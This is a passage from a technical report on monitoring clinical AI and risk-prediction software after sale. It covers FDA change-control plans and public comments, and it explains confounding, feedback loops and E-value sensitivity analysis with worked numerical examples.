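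| 16 | 6.5 years | 8 weeks | About 110 |
| 20 | 18 years | 10 weeks | About 40 |

For one hospital, the lowest limit seems worthwhile, since it gives warning two weeks earlier with only one false alarm every two years. But roughly 700 hospitals use Epic's second model, and a manufacturer that monitored each of them separately at the lowest limit would investigate about six false alarms a week (last column). It could pool the hospitals' data to reduce that number, but then a failure at one hospital could be too diluted to detect in the average.

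Outcomes also arrive late. A hospital may not know how many patients had sepsis until it has coded or reviewed their records. If software predicts death within a year, its predictions can't all be checked until a year later. For the heart-disease flag, some outcomes never arrive. Doctors send mostly flagged patients for an ultrasound scan, so the monitor can count false alarms but not missed disease. A sepsis alert can also change the outcome, if it prompts early treatment that prevents the sepsis.

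The CUSUM in the example can also miss errors because it checks only the total. If the score overestimated risk in surgical patients and underestimated it in cancer patients by the same number of cases, the errors would cancel. Separate sums for each group would reveal them, but each additional sum could also trigger false alarms.

### Why watching the inputs isn't enough

Monitoring only the inputs is quicker and less expensive than collecting outcomes. Software can compare this month's heart rates, ages and laboratory values with last year's in one night, without anyone reviewing a record. This is the best way to catch some faults. For example, a check on the average lactate would reveal a change of units within a day, long before a CUSUM of outcomes would.

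Input monitoring can also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Suppose the average age of 2,000 patients this month is 63, compared with 61 for 2,000 patients last year. With a standard deviation of 18 years, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand comparisons, so a statistical test would flag it. But the score may use age as an input and be just as accurate at 63 as at 61. At larger hospitals, such a test will flag even smaller and less important differences. The FDA accepts that such factors don't always raise concerns about harm to patients, and asks manufacturers to consider how these factors affect safety and effectiveness.

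The opposite error, missing a real drop in performance, is more dangerous. If bacteria that resist the usual antibiotics spread through a region, more patients may develop sepsis even though their inputs look the same as before. Only comparing predictions with outcomes can detect this, so monitoring inputs alone can't show that performance has held up.

### Predetermined change control plans

Once monitoring has found a problem, the manufacturer may want to retrain the model, but device law makes this difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely the same, and generally requires a further submission when it needs to change. A manufacturer might leave a deteriorating model in use while it waits for a new clearance.

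A manufacturer can avoid the wait with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes in the original marketing submission so that the FDA can authorise them together with the device. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency issued final guidance on PCCPs for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

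National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists the three parts of a plan. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for developing, validating and releasing each one, including how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate its performance. The third assesses how the modifications could affect safety and effectiveness.

For the sepsis score, a PCCP might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model once a year on records from additional hospitals, keeping the same inputs, adult patient population and output. The protocol could require the new version to match the old one's true-positive rate at every test hospital, using patient records the developers had never seen. The manufacturer could release a version that passed without asking the FDA again, but would keep the old version in use if the new one failed at any hospital.

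If the company finds that the retrained model also works well in children, it needs a new marketing submission to add them to the labelling, because under this plan the FDA authorised changes for adults only. The guidance sets a similar limit for software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software to reduce false alarms but can't start claiming that it predicts instability.

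The protocol should specify in advance how the manufacturer will select recent patients for the test data and who will keep their records away from the developers. If the manufacturer keeps using test records from before the drift, a model retrained for today's patients could look worse than the one it is meant to replace and fail the protocol's test. But if the manufacturer can choose new test data each time, it can choose data that make the new version look better than it is.

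A PCCP also works only for changes the manufacturer controls. A chatbot built on another company's language model can change when that company updates the model. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to detect unannounced updates.

### The 2025 request for comment

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, but it proposed no new requirements. Its reason for asking was that manufacturers mostly evaluate these devices with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions, according to Law (2025) in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. The questions covered performance metrics, data sources, monitoring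 tools, how people work with the software, and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Malek (2025) in *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

It received more than 100 comments, and Healthcare Dive reports that commenters clearly disagreed about who should do the work. AdvaMed, a trade group for device companies, wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality system rules and warned that duplicative requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves after release, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale.

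That last argument is mistaken because the hospital around a locked model can change even though the model's own calculations can't. The sepsis score in the CUSUM example and the Epic model that Michigan switched off were both locked. A model that updates itself adds a further risk, which is a good reason to monitor it more closely, but locked models still need monitoring.

The American Hospital Association and the American College of Surgeons both wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The hospital association asked for standards that include performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. It pointed out that hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in a model they can't inspect, and that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to monitor software at all. But dividing the work seems unavoidable, because manufacturers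 know the model and hospitals hold the records of outcomes. A duty on manufacturers alone would achieve little if hospitals didn't share their data.

The association also asked the FDA to exclude CDS tools from any monitoring standards, because the Cures Act exempts certain tools from device regulation and some tools are used for only a few months. Software that meets the four criteria is already exempt by law. Excluding all CDS software would also exempt sepsis scores, for which the FDA already requires a monitoring plan.

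Patients asked for a wider definition of failure. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that a faulty output can lead to extra appointments, delayed care and distress, which the usual metrics rarely capture. A CUSUM chart of missed sepsis cases, for example, would not record these harms.

The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed dividing AI devices into tiers. Some would need only the existing safety processes, while others would need either periodic revalidation or continuous performance monitoring. For revalidation, the manufacturer could rerun the software on the test data from its original submission. This would help detect changes in a model that adapts. A locked model would give the same results on the same data, so the rerun would not detect a change in the hospital's patients.

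### Monitoring in practice

Recalls are one sign of how well devices work after clearance. In 2025, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so soon probably existed when the devices went on sale, which suggests that better testing beforehand would have caught some of them. The low overall share of devices recalled, about 6%, could mean that the devices mostly work or that few people are checking for faults.

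Adverse event reports support the second explanation. Babic and colleagues (2025) found only 943 reports for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. The reporting system suits devices that break, but when a sepsis score fails to flag a patient, staff see a late diagnosis and may have no reason to suspect the software. The American Hospital Association also notes that the report form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for AI-specific problems. It suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between its training data and the patients it now serves. These fields would help only after someone had noticed such a difference, so they can't replace monitoring.

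Hospitals do some checking themselves. Nong and colleagues (2025) estimated from a 2023 survey that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had evaluated them for bias. In a federal analysis of the following year's survey, about four in five hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after implementation. However, a hospital could truthfully report this after checking one model once. Evidence of poor performance also does not always lead to action. Four years after the Michigan researchers reported that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly, more than 100 health care organisations still had it.

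### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this willingness to balance the two a notable theme of the paper. The agency also asks how manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional societies should share the work.

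The paper lists several forms of monitoring, which would detect different failures. In periodic re-benchmarking, the manufacturer repeats the pre-sale tests. Like Paragon's revalidation, this can show that an updated language model has become worse, but not that the patients have changed. In sample-based review, independent clinicians check a selection of real inputs and outputs, so they can spot new kinds of patients and mistakes, but only in the cases they review. Drift monitoring covers every case but needs a measurable outcome, and a conversation about chest pain may not have one. A manufacturer offering monitoring in place of earlier evidence would probably need all three.

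Innolitics makes the strongest case for the exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company with no revenue, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics consults for manufacturers, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that some failures can't be predicted, as the pandemic showed. The hospital association had suggested a related exchange in 2025, in which a manufacturer with detailed monitoring plans could clear several uses of one product with fewer 510(k) submissions.

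In comments on the paper, the Coalition for Health AI opposed any trade between evidence from before sale and evidence from after it. It urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to Targeted News Service. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted requirements to rise in proportion to a device's risk, with evidence and controls after sale that suit its intended use. It also warned that sharp category boundaries could lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups argued developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Innolitics also expects manufacturers to do the monitoring, but thinks a trade between the two kinds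 of evidence would still save them time and money.

If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before clearance in exchange for monitoring after sale, it would also need the power to enforce that monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposed controls after sale may require new legal authority. The agency's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after sale to resolve remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the FDA has been reluctant to use this option. Under the current rules, a promise to monitor is most clearly enforceable when it is a special control or a condition of approval. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence in an ordinary 510(k) without such a control, it could get neither a stronger study before clearance nor the monitoring afterward.

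Substituting monitoring for earlier testing is easiest to defend when errors do little harm and are noticed quickly. This might be true of software that advises on a poison ivy rash, because the patient knows within days whether the cream worked. The substitution is much harder to defend for a sepsis score. In the CUSUM example, a monitor that worked as designed took eight weeks to raise an alarm, and in that time the hospital had 33 more cases than the score predicted. Monitoring detects a failure by counting the patients affected, so the FDA should accept it in place of earlier testing only if a failure is likely to affect few patients and cause only reversible harm.

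## Where unmeasured confounding enters decision support

The tests and monitors described so far can miss confounding, which occurs when a factor influences both which treatment patients get and how they fare. A developer can compare patients who are alike on that factor if the records include it, but may not know that an unmeasured confounder exists.

### A drug that does nothing

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment using potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen to a patient with the drug, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference between the two. But the patient's record contains only the outcome under the treatment received, A, which is 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug.

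A developer can still estimate the average effect from records if the treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike. Random assignment makes them alike apart from chance differences. Without it, the developer usually has to assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics X, the doctor's choice of treatment A was independent of the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1). Statisticians call this assumption conditional exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding. The developer can't confirm it from the records, because it concerns outcomes that never occurred.

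An invented example shows what can happen when the assumption is false. A drug has no effect on survival. Half of 1,000 patients are frail, but their records do not show it. Of the frail patients, 40% die, compared with 10% of the others. Doctors worry about side effects, so they give the drug to 20% of the frail patients and 80% of the others.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
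| Frail | 40 of 100 died (40%) | 160 of 400 died (40%) |
| Not frail | 40 of 400 died (10%) | 10 of 100 died (10%) |
| All patients | 80 of 500 died (16%) | 170 of 500 died (34%) |

The developer sees only the last row. The risk ratio is 16% divided by 34%, or 0.47, so the drug seems to prevent more than half of the deaths. In fact, 25% of the patients would die whether everyone took it or nobody did.

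A tool trained on these records predicts a 16% risk of death with the drug and 34% without it, and recommends the drug to everyone. It passes validation on held-out records from the same hospital, because the same doctors chose the treatments in the same way. Collecting more records makes the error harder to notice, because the confidence interval narrows around the same wrong estimate. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.37 to 0.60 with 1,000 patients and from 0.46 to 0.48 with 100,000.

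Suppose the hospital follows the tool and gives everyone the drug. As before, 25% of patients die, but now more patients have side effects. The tool predicted that 16% would die, so a drift monitor would raise an alarm. The manufacturer might conclude that the hospital's patients had become sicker, when in fact the drug had never worked. Retraining on the new records alone would not reveal the mistake, because those records include no untreated patients for comparison.

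### How confounding differs from dataset shift

Unlike dataset shift, which requires two datasets that differ, confounding can mislead a developer who has only one. In the example, it did so even though the training and validation records were alike. The two problems occur together when the hidden factor, or the way doctors respond to it, differs between hospitals. The next table extends the example to four hospitals, with the same useless drug and the same death rates.

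| Hospital | Frail patients | Doctors treat | Deaths, treated | Deaths, untreated | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer trained the tool | 50% | 20% of frail, 80% of others | 16% | 34% | 0.47 |
| Fewer frail patients | 20% | 20% of frail, 80% of others | 12% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Doctors ignore frailty | 50% | 50% of both groups | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |
| Doctors favour frail patients | 50% | 80% of frail, 20% of others | 34% | 16% | 2.13 |

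At the hospital with fewer frail patients, the tool overestimates everyone's risk. A developer would see this as ordinary miscalibration and scale the predictions down, but the drug's false advantage would remain. At the last two hospitals, the advantage disappears or reverses, so external validation would show that something is wrong.

Testing at several sites can expose confounding, but only if doctors at those sites choose treatments differently. Even then, the developer would see only that the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y given X), differed between sites, which could also happen if the drug worked in some populations and not in others.

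### Four claims a product can make

Whether unmeasured confounding matters depends on what the manufacturer says the product does.

| Claim | Example | Does unmeasured confounding threaten it? |
|---|---|---|
| The output matches a diagnostic reference standard | The heart-disease flag agrees with an ultrasound scan | Generally not, because the claim compares no treatments |
| The output predicts risk under current care | 4% of patients like this one develop sepsis | Not while care stays the same, but it does if users treat the figure as the risk under different care |
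| The output shows which treatment is better for this patient | Drug A will work better than drug B | Yes, directly, unless the evidence comes from randomised treatment |
| Using the product improves outcomes | Fewer patients die of sepsis after a hospital adopts the score | It depends on the study: random assignment removes the threat, while a comparison with hospitals that chose not to adopt the score does not |

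A diagnostic claim has a related weakness called verification bias, which arises if only some patients get the reference test. Suppose doctors order an ultrasound for an unflagged patient only if the patient seems breathless, and nobody records the breathlessness. Unflagged patients who are scanned will then have more heart disease than those who aren't, so using only the scanned patients will overstate the share of unflagged patients whose disease the software missed. A manufacturer can avoid this by scanning everyone in the study, or a random sample.

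In the lifecycle draft guidance, the FDA uses "confounding" differently, to mean features of the data that affect how well a device performs, such as the ruler in the melanoma photographs. A manufacturer could remove every such feature and the tool could still recommend the useless drug, because the frailty problem comes from how doctors chose the treatment.

### The asthma and pneumonia case

It is harder to say whether confounding threatens a prediction of risk under current care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, which comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic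 regression, a simpler method.

A third method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. This was true in the data because hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. In a 2017 talk, Caruana added a second reason, that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

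The rule correctly predicted risk under current care, but it was dangerous as a guide to who could safely go home, because the patients' low risk depended on the intensive care that the tool would have recommended against.

Later researchers have disagreed about what went wrong. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the hospitals' treatment policy a confounding factor. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that the model predicted the wrong quantity, because its users wanted the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality. The second explanation better fits the definition of confounding used here. Asthma influenced both treatment and survival, but it was in the data. The treatment was the missing variable, since the 46 inputs in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed do not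 include intensive care. Equal care is still not quite the right target for an admission decision, because the hospital needs to know each patient's risk if sent home.

Unmeasured confounding becomes a threat when the developer tries to estimate the risk of sending asthma patients home. The estimate would have to come from the asthma patients whom doctors did send home. There were probably few of them, and doctors may have chosen those who looked well in ways the records don't show. Their survival would then make going home seem safer than it would be for other asthma patients.

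The project's researchers could have corrected the asthma error in the neural networks, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Their caution was justified by a later study, in which Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate model whose parts a person can read to data from 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it.

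A readable model lets an expert delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Either is better than leaving the term alone, but the data don't show how large the new value should be. If the expert deletes the term, other inputs that carry some of the same information, such as wheezing, may remain in the model.

### When the inputs contain the doctor's judgement

A sepsis score can have a similar problem if its inputs include doctors' actions, such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's first model. These orders improve the predictions because they reflect what the doctor noticed but didn't record. But a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point may come too late to help.

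Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that this matters in practice. They cite an evaluation of an early Epic sepsis model whose AUROC was 0.62 when it included all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance, when the evaluation excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. A similar analysis of an updated version excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC range across sites fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

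Yang and colleagues point out that such a drop doesn't measure exactly how much a model relies on doctors, because excluding predictions also changes which patients remain in the analysis. Ordinary checks for data leakage won't find this reliance, because the doctor's order was already in the record when the software made its prediction.

### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

Any risk score in use can change the outcomes it predicts, as a sepsis alert does when it prompts early treatment. Jean Feng of the University of California San Francisco and FDA scientists wrote two studies on how to monitor software in this situation. The FDA funded the first, but neither represents the agency's official position.

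The first, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), considers a model that predicts a patient's outcome under standard care, Y(0). A hospital can't observe that outcome in patients who get extra treatment, so it might monitor the model only in those who get standard care. But if doctors give extra treatment to the patients flagged as high risk, most of those left have low predicted risk, and the model's average accuracy among them differs from its accuracy in all patients. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of patients who usually get extra treatment, but the weights are hard to estimate because they change as doctors' trust in the software changes.

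Feng and colleagues instead compare predicted with actual risk among patients who have the same prediction. If one of two assumptions holds, this comparison stays unbiased even when doctors treat more or fewer high-risk patients.

The first assumption is conditional exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding. Treated and untreated patients must have the same risk under standard care if they have the same prediction and match on any other recorded factors in the analysis.

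The second assumption allows for an unmeasured confounder, but its effect must stay constant over time. Suppose that 30% of all patients with a predicted risk of 30% would develop septic shock under standard care. Doctors give extra treatment to those who look worst, so only 22% of the others develop it. The 8-point gap is selection bias. If the true risk rises to 40% and the gap stays at 8 points, the monitor measures a rise from 22% to 32%, which is the correct 10-point increase. But if doctors also become better at spotting the sickest patients, and the gap grows to 14 points, the monitor measures a rise only from 22% to 26% and may miss most of the change.

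The gap can stay constant if doctors keep using the hidden factor as before, the software sometimes leads them to add treatment but never to drop a treatment they had already chosen, and the hidden factor adds the same amount to a patient's risk throughout.

#### The method and the simulations

The monitor is a version of the cumulative sum chart, adapted to a model whose initial performance is uncertain and whose mix of untreated patients keeps changing. It works as follows:

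1. Use an initial group of untreated patients to estimate the relation between predicted and actual risk.
2. For each later untreated patient, subtract the expected risk from the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), using estimates from earlier patients only.
3. Weight the difference by the patient's predictors and add up the results from every possible starting date. Keep the largest total.
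4. Raise an alarm if that total exceeds a limit calculated from simulated data in which performance doesn't change.

In the logistic regression version, the total after patient t is C(t) = max over s of ‖Σ Zᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ)‖, where the sum runs from patient s to patient t, Z is the set of predictors, Y is the outcome and p is the expected risk. If the constant-bias assumption is the only one that holds, the method has to model changes in percentage points instead of log-odds, because the bias cancels only when one risk is subtracted from another.

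The target false alarm rate in the simulations was 10%. The actual rate was above 10% when the initial group was small, but approached it as the group grew. With a continually retrained logistic regression model, the rate was close to 10% on the percentage-point scale but 16% on the log-odds scale. With a more complex model built from decision trees, the rates were 19% and 24%, because recalibration didn't keep the model's predictions accurate throughout.

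Doctors' trust in the software sometimes delayed detection of changes in patients' underlying risk. In one scenario, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This had little effect on detection when the underlying risk changed for low-risk and high-risk patients alike. When the change was concentrated in high-risk patients, the alarm came much later because most of the affected patients had been treated and so dropped out of the monitored group.

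Feng and colleagues also violated the assumption of constant bias by making doctors rely more on the hidden factor. In the worst case, this change coincided with the decline in performance, and the monitor's statistical power (its chance of detecting the decline) dropped by 30%. They consider this case unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when performance declined. But a single event, such as a pandemic or a new treatment protocol, could change both doctors' reliance on the hidden factor and the software's performance without anyone knowing about the decline.

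In their case study, Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using a San Francisco hospital registry of 2,434 patients, and simulated monitoring it from mid-December 2019. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 and estimated that the change had begun in May. They list three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. Treatment habits and patients may have changed together. Because they assumed no unmeasured confounding given the prediction alone, the alarm is good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence that the model itself got worse.

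With retraining after every 10 patients, the model's AUROC recovered from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63, and the monitor detected no change in calibration.

#### Choosing what to monitor

The second study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares several monitors for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the clinician decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. If clinicians mostly book appointments for high-risk patients, the positive predictive value calculated from the raw records is too low, and the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who avoid readmission) is too high.

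The researchers tried three criteria, each with two kinds of data: routine records and data from patients whose follow-up was randomly assigned. Some of the monitors need positivity, meaning every kind of patient has some chance of getting either option.

| What the monitor checks | Assumptions with random follow-up | Assumptions with routine records |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity | Positivity and no unmeasured confounding |
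| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | Positivity | Positivity and no unmeasured confounding |
| Whether the predictions are overconfident for any subgroup | None | No unmeasured confounding |

In 12 simulated scenarios, the true risk of readmission rose by 10% or 20% after 500 patients, either for everyone or for part of the population. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, but was one of the slowest in other scenarios. Among the monitors that adjusted for follow-up, the check for overconfidence consistently had the most power. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients who got follow-up, who were less common in routine care, but slowed it when the change affected patients who didn't.

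Feng and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence check with routine records is a reasonable choice for this model. It doesn't require randomisation or a preliminary study of how clinicians assign follow-up. But it assumes no unmeasured confounding, and the simulations did not test what happens when that assumption fails. For example, a nurse might book appointments for patients who seem confused about their medicines, and the records don't show that confusion. The monitor could then register a change in the nurse's habits as a change in the model, or miss a real decline.

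The study also renames the problem "interfering medical interventions". The 2022 study called it "confounding medical interventions", but strictly speaking, a prediction that leads to treatment doesn't confound the relation between the treatment and the outcome.

### Accurate models that cause harm

A tool can also harm patients while its predictions remain accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would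 benefit most.

Invented numbers show how the harm can look like success. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients of each kind. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

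The hospital had treated everyone, so its records contained no information about what would happen without radiotherapy. The mistake, which involves no unmeasured confounder, was to use a prediction of outcomes under current care as if it showed who needed the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases can arise even in a simple setting, with two kinds of patient and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. In their numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it changes treatment, the change does not affect outcomes. These results are exact only in their simplified setting, whereas most hospitals treat some patients and not others.

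They criticise the FDA's principles on machine learning and planned changes because the monitoring these describe seems to focus on predictive performance. Their objection is strongest when only the AUROC is monitored. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have raised an alarm, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But the same kind of alarm can also occur when a model helps patients. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that a hospital might then abandon a useful tool, such as one whose predictions of dangerously low blood pressure lead doctors to prevent it.

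Retraining can make the harm worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves a scarce machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model estimates a 0% chance for similar patients, even if the machine has improved and could now save some of them.

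Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a tool improves outcomes with a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which groups of clinicians get access to the tool. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Comparing outcomes before and after a tool's introduction is cheaper, but other changes at the hospital can distort the result.

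Hospitals can also keep a small comparison group. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes withholding the treatment a model recommends from some patients to collect data, which is hard to justify if the treatment probably works. Feng and colleagues mention the milder option of randomly withholding only the model's recommendation where this is ethical, so doctors still treat those patients as they see fit.

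None of these designs directly shows which of two drugs suits a particular patient. For that, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest models that estimate the outcome under each treatment. Such models need either large randomised trials with detailed patient data or routine records in which "no unmeasured confounding" is a believable assumption. A developer with only routine records can't prove this assumption, but can calculate how strong unmeasured confounding would have to be to eliminate the recommended drug's apparent advantage.

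## How sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding works

A sensitivity analysis takes the treatment effect estimated from the records and calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain it away. In *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of a US government guide to comparing treatments using non-randomised data, Delaney and Seeger recommend reporting how much the estimate would change if such a factor existed. If only an implausibly strong factor could explain away the effect, the result is fairly robust.

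### Cornfield's argument about smoking

The method comes from the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. By the 1950s several studies had found far more lung cancer in smokers, but nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke. Sceptics suggested that an unmeasured characteristic caused the cancer and also made people more likely to smoke. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), replied that smokers' risk was too high for this explanation.

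Suppose smoking is harmless and an unmeasured factor, X, causes the extra lung cancers among smokers. If only people with X got lung cancer, the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk would equal the ratio of X's prevalence among smokers to its prevalence among non-smokers. Any cancers among people without X would bring the risk ratio closer to 1. So the prevalence ratio must be at least as large as the risk ratio.

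*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that the risk ratio for lung cancer, compared with non-smokers, was about 9 for smokers and about 60 for heavy smokers. Suppose an unmeasured characteristic fully explained these ratios. If 5% of non-smokers had it, at least 45% of smokers would need to have it. Even if every heavy smoker had it, no more than 1 in 60 non-smokers could, and nobody could name a characteristic that fit this pattern.

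Zwahlen points out that Cornfield and colleagues couldn't refute every objection, and that besides the calculation, they relied on consistent findings across populations and on the higher risk among people who smoked more.

### The bounding factor and the E-value

Cornfield's condition covers only how unevenly X is spread between the groups. It leaves out how strongly X affects the disease. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined the two links in one formula. Call them a and b:

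- a is the largest ratio between how common any level of the confounder is in one treatment group and how common it is in the other.
- b is the largest ratio between the risks of the outcome at any two levels of the confounder, within either treatment group.

Such a confounder can distort a risk ratio by at most the bounding factor, B = a × b / (a + b − 1).

The formula is easy to derive for a factor that patients either have or lack. Suppose the treatment has no effect, the factor multiplies the risk of death by b, and the proportion of patients with the factor is p₁ in the group that does worse and p₀ in the other. The apparent risk ratio is then (1 + p₁(b − 1)) / (1 + p₀(b − 1)). If p₁ can be at most a times p₀, this ratio is largest when everyone in the worse group has the factor, so that p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/a. Substituting these values gives B. Ding and VanderWeele proved that the same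 limit holds for any number of confounders, with any number of levels, even if the treatment's effect differs between levels.

We can apply the formula to the useless drug from the frailty example, where 16% of treated and 34% of untreated patients died. The risk ratio of 0.47 is below 1, so we invert it, which gives 2.13 for going without the drug. Frail patients made up 80% of the untreated group and 20% of the treated group, so a is 4. They died four times as often as the others, so b is also 4. The bounding factor is 16/7, or about 2.29. This is more than 2.13, so frailty could account for the drug's entire apparent advantage.

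The developer doesn't know a and b, but can ask how large they would have to be. If they are equal, the smallest value that could explain the result away is the E-value. Setting a = b = E and B equal to the observed ratio RR gives E² = RR(2E − 1), and the solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio of 2.13, the E-value is about 3.7. If one link is weaker than this, the other has to be stronger:

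| How many times as common frailty is among untreated patients | How many times it must multiply the risk of death to explain the result |
|---|---|
| 2 | No value is large enough |
| 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.7 |

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the name "E-value" and recommended also calculating it for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. With 1,000 patients, the interval for the drug's risk ratio runs from 0.37 to 0.60. The inverse of 0.60 is about 1.67, which gives an E-value of 2.7. A confounder of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant without removing the estimated effect.

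Two breastfeeding examples show how much E-values can differ. In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk, which gives E-values of 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the confidence limit. Another study found that breastfed children had a risk ratio of 0.80 for leukaemia. The p-value was below 0.001, so chance was an unlikely explanation, but the E-values were only 1.8 and 1.4. VanderWeele and Ding thought a confounder of strength 1.4 was not implausible.

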